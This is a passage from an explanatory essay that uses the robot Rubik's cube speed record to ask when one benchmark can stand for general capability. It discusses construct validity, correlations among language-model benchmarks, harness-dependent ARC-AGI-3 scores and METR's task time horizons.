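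Sakana's two models, Fugu and Fugu-Ultra, and one of three unnamed competitors wrote programs that solved all 300 cubes. The other two competitors' programs crashed before solving any. Sakana was testing its own products. Each model also had only one attempt, so a crash may reflect a single careless mistake more than a lack of ability. The successes are stronger evidence about ability than the crashes. Fugu's solutions averaged 21.15 moves, about as short as those the record robots use.

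The program took 1.9 seconds per cube, more than 20 times as long as the record solve. Slower programs in Sakana's test took about 70 seconds and saved roughly one move. Both times fit easily within the 30 minutes that Gao and colleagues allowed, so a model that can write such a program should pass their deep scrambles in text form, where every model scored zero in 2025. This is a prediction, because Sakana ran a different test, and it doesn't extend to the corner view.

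Robot builders can also leave the solving to a conventional program and use a language model for the rest. In *Structured Task Solving via Modular Embodied Intelligence* (2025), a special program found the moves and a language model handled the code for the robot. The program succeeded 90 percent of the time and the language model 92.76 percent. If the two parts failed independently, both would succeed about 83 percent of the time. The 90 percent is surprising because a standard two-phase solver works on every valid cube.

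### Which parts of a record machine transfer?

The solver is the easiest part to reuse, but only in other machines that solve the same puzzle. OpenAI's hand, ANYmal and the MIT machine all used Kociemba's algorithm. It works only on the 3×3×3 cube, and even a 4×4×4 needs a different program.

Most of what makes the record machines fast depends on the cube's fixed centres. The claws hold the cube by these centres, so it can't move in its mounting. The builders therefore know every position in advance and can store each turn as a predefined motion curve. The claws and the fixed mounting don't transfer to tasks where the object has no fixed centres to hold.

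Some of the techniques behind fast vision carry over to other tasks. Short exposures, low-resolution images and a small network that reads raw colour values would suit many factory jobs in which known parts pass a fixed camera under constant light. The trained network would not work elsewhere, because Mitsubishi's engineers fitted it to six colours and to the shadows of their robot's claws. The same approach would not have solved OpenAI's problem either, because a faster camera does not help when one of the robot's fingers covers a square.

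Motor control is the part of robot speedcubing that is most useful outside puzzles. Mitsubishi Electric claims that its record demonstrates the skills it uses to wind coils for motors. Realitatea's *Record mondial. Un robot japonez a rezolvat celebrul Cub Rubik* reports that the team applied technology for positioning wire in the motors of air conditioners and fans.

The claim is plausible because a winding machine, like the robot, has to start and stop quickly, settle in an exact position without vibrating and keep several motors in step. The engineer Nakaue's article on the robot covers both machines and explains the control methods in more detail than a press release usually does. But the company sells motors, controllers and cameras of the kind the robot uses, so it has a commercial reason to present the record as proof of its factory technology.

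Mitsubishi Electric says it applied skills from its factories to solving the cube. New Atlas reported the reverse, writing that the robot's "day job" is improving motor manufacturing. The only benefit from the cube to the factory that the company mentions is motivation. Yuji Yoshimura, the head of its production engineering centre, said the record had encouraged engineers to develop their skills further.

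A winding machine has to work all day, while the robot needed only one good solve, so the engineers could reuse their methods for reducing vibration and timing the motors in a factory, but not the robot's settings. The evidence for a benefit to manufacturing would be stronger if a winding machine made more coils per hour, or fewer faulty ones, after the cube project than before. Mitsubishi Electric's announcement gives no such figures.

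## When can one benchmark stand for general capability?

A benchmark, or standard test for comparing systems, can stand for general capability only under conditions that few benchmarks meet. Its scores must rise and fall with scores on other tasks, and must come from systems that were not built specifically for that test. The rules must stay the same, the scores must have room to improve, and people must know what a given score means in practice. The rules for the robot cube record have stayed fairly consistent, and the record had plenty of room to improve until recently, but it fails the other conditions.

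### What construct validity means

Construct validity is how well a test score supports a claim about a wider ability. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for things they could not observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to benchmarks for language models. The paper separates the ability of interest from the task and from the metric that turns answers into a score. For GSM8K, a widely used maths test, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric counts answers that exactly match the reference answer.

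The cube record measures how many seconds a machine takes to solve one scrambled cube. Apart from the timing problems, it is about as valid as a test of solving speed can be, but it is a very weak measure of robot dexterity or machine intelligence. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K similarly, considering it generally valid as a test of grade-school maths but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning.

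Many published benchmarks only weakly support the claims based on them. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0 percent of the papers used statistical tests or reported the uncertainty of their scores.

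The reviewers agreed only moderately with each other. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the shortage of real-world tasks and statistics is too large for reviewer disagreement to explain.

### Do other scores move with it?

A general ability should show up as agreement between tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that general intelligence in psychology means that abilities are correlated, not simply that there are many of them. There are two things to check, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Tests of the same ability should agree, and tests of different abilities should agree less. The simplest model of this is:

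**score = loading × shared ability + ability specific to the test + error**

A benchmark's loading is how strongly it depends on the ability it shares with other benchmarks. A benchmark with a high loading can partly stand in for the others, but one with a loading near zero measures only performance on its own task.

Scores on different language-model benchmarks are strongly correlated. The research organisation Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one index, and its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the weighted sums of scores that best capture the differences between models. The first sum captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight. Epoch AI also found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The figure was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs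 from different categories. Squaring 0.73 gives 0.53, so models' ranks on one benchmark typically account for about half of the variation in their ranks on another.

Part of this agreement arises because newer models beat older ones on almost everything, so any two benchmarks that cover many years will rank the models similarly, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The cube records show how this can mislead. On eight dates of robot runs from January 2009 to November 2026, the standing robot and human records have a rank correlation of exactly 1 because both only ever fall, even though better motors don't help people solve cubes faster. The amounts by which the two records fell between those dates have a correlation of about 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven intervals.

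Researchers also disagree about how many shared abilities there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study of language models found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found a single general ability.

Even a strong shared factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". The deep explanation is that one underlying ability drives all the scores, so improving it improves everything. The contingent explanation is that the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, much smaller pattern in the scores. Anthropic's Claude models tended to be good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced maths, which fits what the company had chosen to work on.

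If benchmark scores correlate only because developers pay for progress on all the benchmarks, one benchmark stops predicting the others as soon as developers stop paying for progress on them. The robot cube is an extreme case, because its builders worked on nothing else. Nobody can calculate the record's loading on a general capability factor, because the record machines have no scores on other tasks. Even the record for the 4×4×4 cube hardly moved while the 3×3×3 record fell 32-fold.

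### Systems built for the test

The best-known criticism of general-purpose benchmarks is *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), which predates most of today's language models. Its title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that claims to contain everything. Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can represent general ability, just as no museum can hold the whole world.

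Their two main examples were GLUE, a set of language tasks, and ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for ideas and chose among the 30 proposals largely on practical grounds such as licensing. In ImageNet's 2011 version, 45 percent of the images came from the United States, and about 1 percent each from China and India. Companies nevertheless drew broad conclusions from such tests. In January 2021, Microsoft called a model's better-than-human score on GLUE's successor a milestone toward general AI.

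Raji and colleagues were right that these collections were arbitrary, but an arbitrary sample can still be informative if scores on it predict scores elsewhere. Epoch AI's correlations suggest that scores on language-model benchmarks now often do. Raji and colleagues' argument is harder to answer where builders can design a system around the test. In an early example from the 1960s, AI researchers concentrated on searching deeply through possible moves, which worked well for chess, and neglected other problems and methods.

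Bean and colleagues describe the same process in language models. When many people try to improve one score, they keep the techniques that suit that test, even if everybody acts in good faith. Models may also have seen the questions, or similar ones, during training. Models did significantly worse on a new set of problems similar to those in GSM8K, which suggests that this happened with GSM8K.

Cube builders openly went much further in tailoring their machines to the test. When they replaced robotic hands with motors that turned the faces directly, the record became a worse measure of general robot ability, because the easiest way to save time was to remove everything that solving the cube didn't require.

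### One model, two scores

Stable rules matter as much for general systems as for cube robots. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an AI model has to work out the rules and the goal. A harness is a program that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember between moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two sets of scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

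The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
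| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort levels. At high effort on both harnesses, the gap is wider, at 54.8 against 99.9 percent. The harness mattered more than any reasoning setting, since Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort still scored 34 points more than its best result on the Standard harness.

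OpenAI had already run into this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled its scores. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a score of 99.9 percent and claimed that the model "saturates" the test.

Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from a different harness, Standard. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose eightfold, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, but mixing the two harnesses makes the rise look thirteenfold.

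Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the adapter to measure what a model can do with its maker's own tools. A trend line can use either score, but it has to use the same one throughout. ARC Prize now publishes both with labels, but no one has done this for TOKUFASTbot's video and official times.

The Guinness series meets this standard reasonably well, although builders have modified their cubes and the exact moments when the clock starts and stops are uncertain.

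### How much room is left?

Astra's score of 99.9 percent also means that ARC-AGI-3 can measure almost no further improvement on that harness. Near the top of a percentage scale, large differences in reliability look tiny. Going from 98.0 to 99.9 percent adds less than 2 points but removes 95 percent of the shortfall from 100 percent. After that, a model could become far more capable without any effect on its score. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

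Cube-solving times have a lower limit. If the fastest possible solve takes 35 to 65 milliseconds, Sub1 Reloaded's 2016 record was 10 to 18 times the minimum, which left room for three or four more halvings. The current record of 81 milliseconds leaves room for about one at most. The record could therefore level off in the next few years while robots keep improving at other tasks.

### The case for extrapolating

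Some benchmark trends have held up much better than the cube's. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, called the 50 percent time horizon. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

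METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve is:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))**

The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer and averages about 0.6 on METR's original tasks. With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 86 percent of 15-minute tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 14 percent of 16-hour tasks.

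METR's trend meets several conditions that the cube record doesn't. It covers more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of the models are general-purpose products, and METR applies the same method to all of them. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and the points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer quotes this judgement in a critical article, *Against the METR graph*.

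METR also tested whether the trend carries over to other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar calculation to nine existing benchmarks and looked at self-driving separately:

| Kind of task | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
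| Tesla's self-driving | – | About 20 months |

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but the rates differed widely. Over five years, a doubling every four months multiplies a score by about 33,000, while self-driving's pace multiplies it by eight. The levels differed too. Epoch AI gives the example of simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds, on which the best systems of the time scored little more than 40 percent. Someone who knew only the software horizon would have been roughly right about the pace of computer use but would have overestimated its level by about two years of progress.

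The comparison has its own weaknesses, most of which METR lists. For many of the benchmarks, nobody had timed people on every task, so METR had to estimate how long some tasks take people. All the benchmarks are easy to score, which makes it easier to train models on similar tasks. The benchmarks include almost no work from management or nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. In video tests, the length of the video hardly affected how difficult the questions were, so a horizon in minutes of video would not be meaningful.

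By May 2026, models had improved so much that METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. The formula helps to explain why. A model with a 32-hour horizon would succeed on about 65 percent of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 64-hour horizon on about 77 percent. If the set contained ten such tasks, that would be a difference of about one success, so one extra success could double a model's estimated horizon.

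METR's next update, in November 2026, included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal took these figures from another news outlet, but they fit the title of METR's own post. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

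The update also tested work that a program can't mark automatically, and the models did much worse on it. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the exponential trend has continued on tasks with checkable answers, but it is much less certain that it extends to work that depends on judgement.

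### From a score to useful work

A forecast about jobs or factories must also connect the score to what people can do with the system. How useful a score is depends on the task. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80 percent accuracy might be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day's work in any job. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success, while an employee relies on background knowledge and other people. A 50 percent success rate is also an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

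In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares data on real work inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts that use METR's trend. He concludes that the forecasts greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Employees may give better models harder work, which would hold down the success rate, so the comparison doesn't prove that the models themselves improved more slowly. Still, it shows that nobody can yet convert a benchmark horizon into a workplace one with much confidence.

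Humanoid robots are a simpler example of a high score with little practical use so far. In August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, 2 percent faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to Japan Today's *Chinese humanoid robots smash human records in 100 meters sprint*. Experts told reporters that humanoids were still used mostly for demonstrations, performances and research.

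The sprint is a better test of robots than the cube record in one respect. It is limited to humanoids, so builders can't outrun Bolt by replacing the legs with wheels. A cube contest limited to robotic hands would have a similar advantage. But a robot can run fast on a prepared track without being able to open a door or pick up a cup.

The high jump at the same games shows why two years of results are too few to support a forecast. The best humanoid jumped 0.95 metres in 2025 and 2.88 metres in 2026, and the same proportional improvement would mean 8.7 metres in 2027. The winning sprinter and jumper came from the same company, so the two results may have improved together because that company worked on both. A single robot's combined score across many of the games' 51 events would be a far better measure of general ability than the best time in one.

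The cube record has the weakest connection to practical use, because nobody needs a cube solved in 81 milliseconds and any benefit to coil winding has not been measured.

### A forecast from November 2016

In late November 2016, a forecaster using only the cube records to predict what robots would be like ten years later would have had six official times, from RuBot II's 64 seconds to Sub1 Reloaded's 0.637 seconds.

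The safest prediction was that a robot would still be faster than any person. The human record was 4.74 seconds, more than seven times as long as the robot's. At the rate people had improved since 2006, they would have needed about 25 years to match Sub1 Reloaded. The forecaster could also have predicted that the robot record would probably fall, because six builders or teams had already tried to break it and it had fallen twice that year.

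How far it would fall was a much harder question:

| Assumption in 2016 | Halving time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average pace since 2009 | 14 months | 0.002 s |
| Pace of the slowest stretch, 2011–2015 | 41 months | 0.085 s |
| No further progress | – | 0.637 s |

The middle forecast is very close to the actual 0.081 seconds, but only by luck. Nothing in the records favoured the pace of the slow stretch over the average pace, and later records followed neither. A range based on the records alone would have run from 0.002 to 0.637 seconds, a factor of more than 300.

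The forecaster had no grounds for predicting how robots would perform at other tasks. If the 14-month halving time had applied to robots in general, they would have been about 360 times as fast by 2026. But the best measured robot hand that year needed more than two minutes to solve a 2×2×2 cube.

The record would have been equally misleading as a sign that AI had stagnated. It fell by only a fifth between 2018 and May 2024, but in the last five of those years, the length of task that AI models could complete doubled about nine times, based on METR's average rate.
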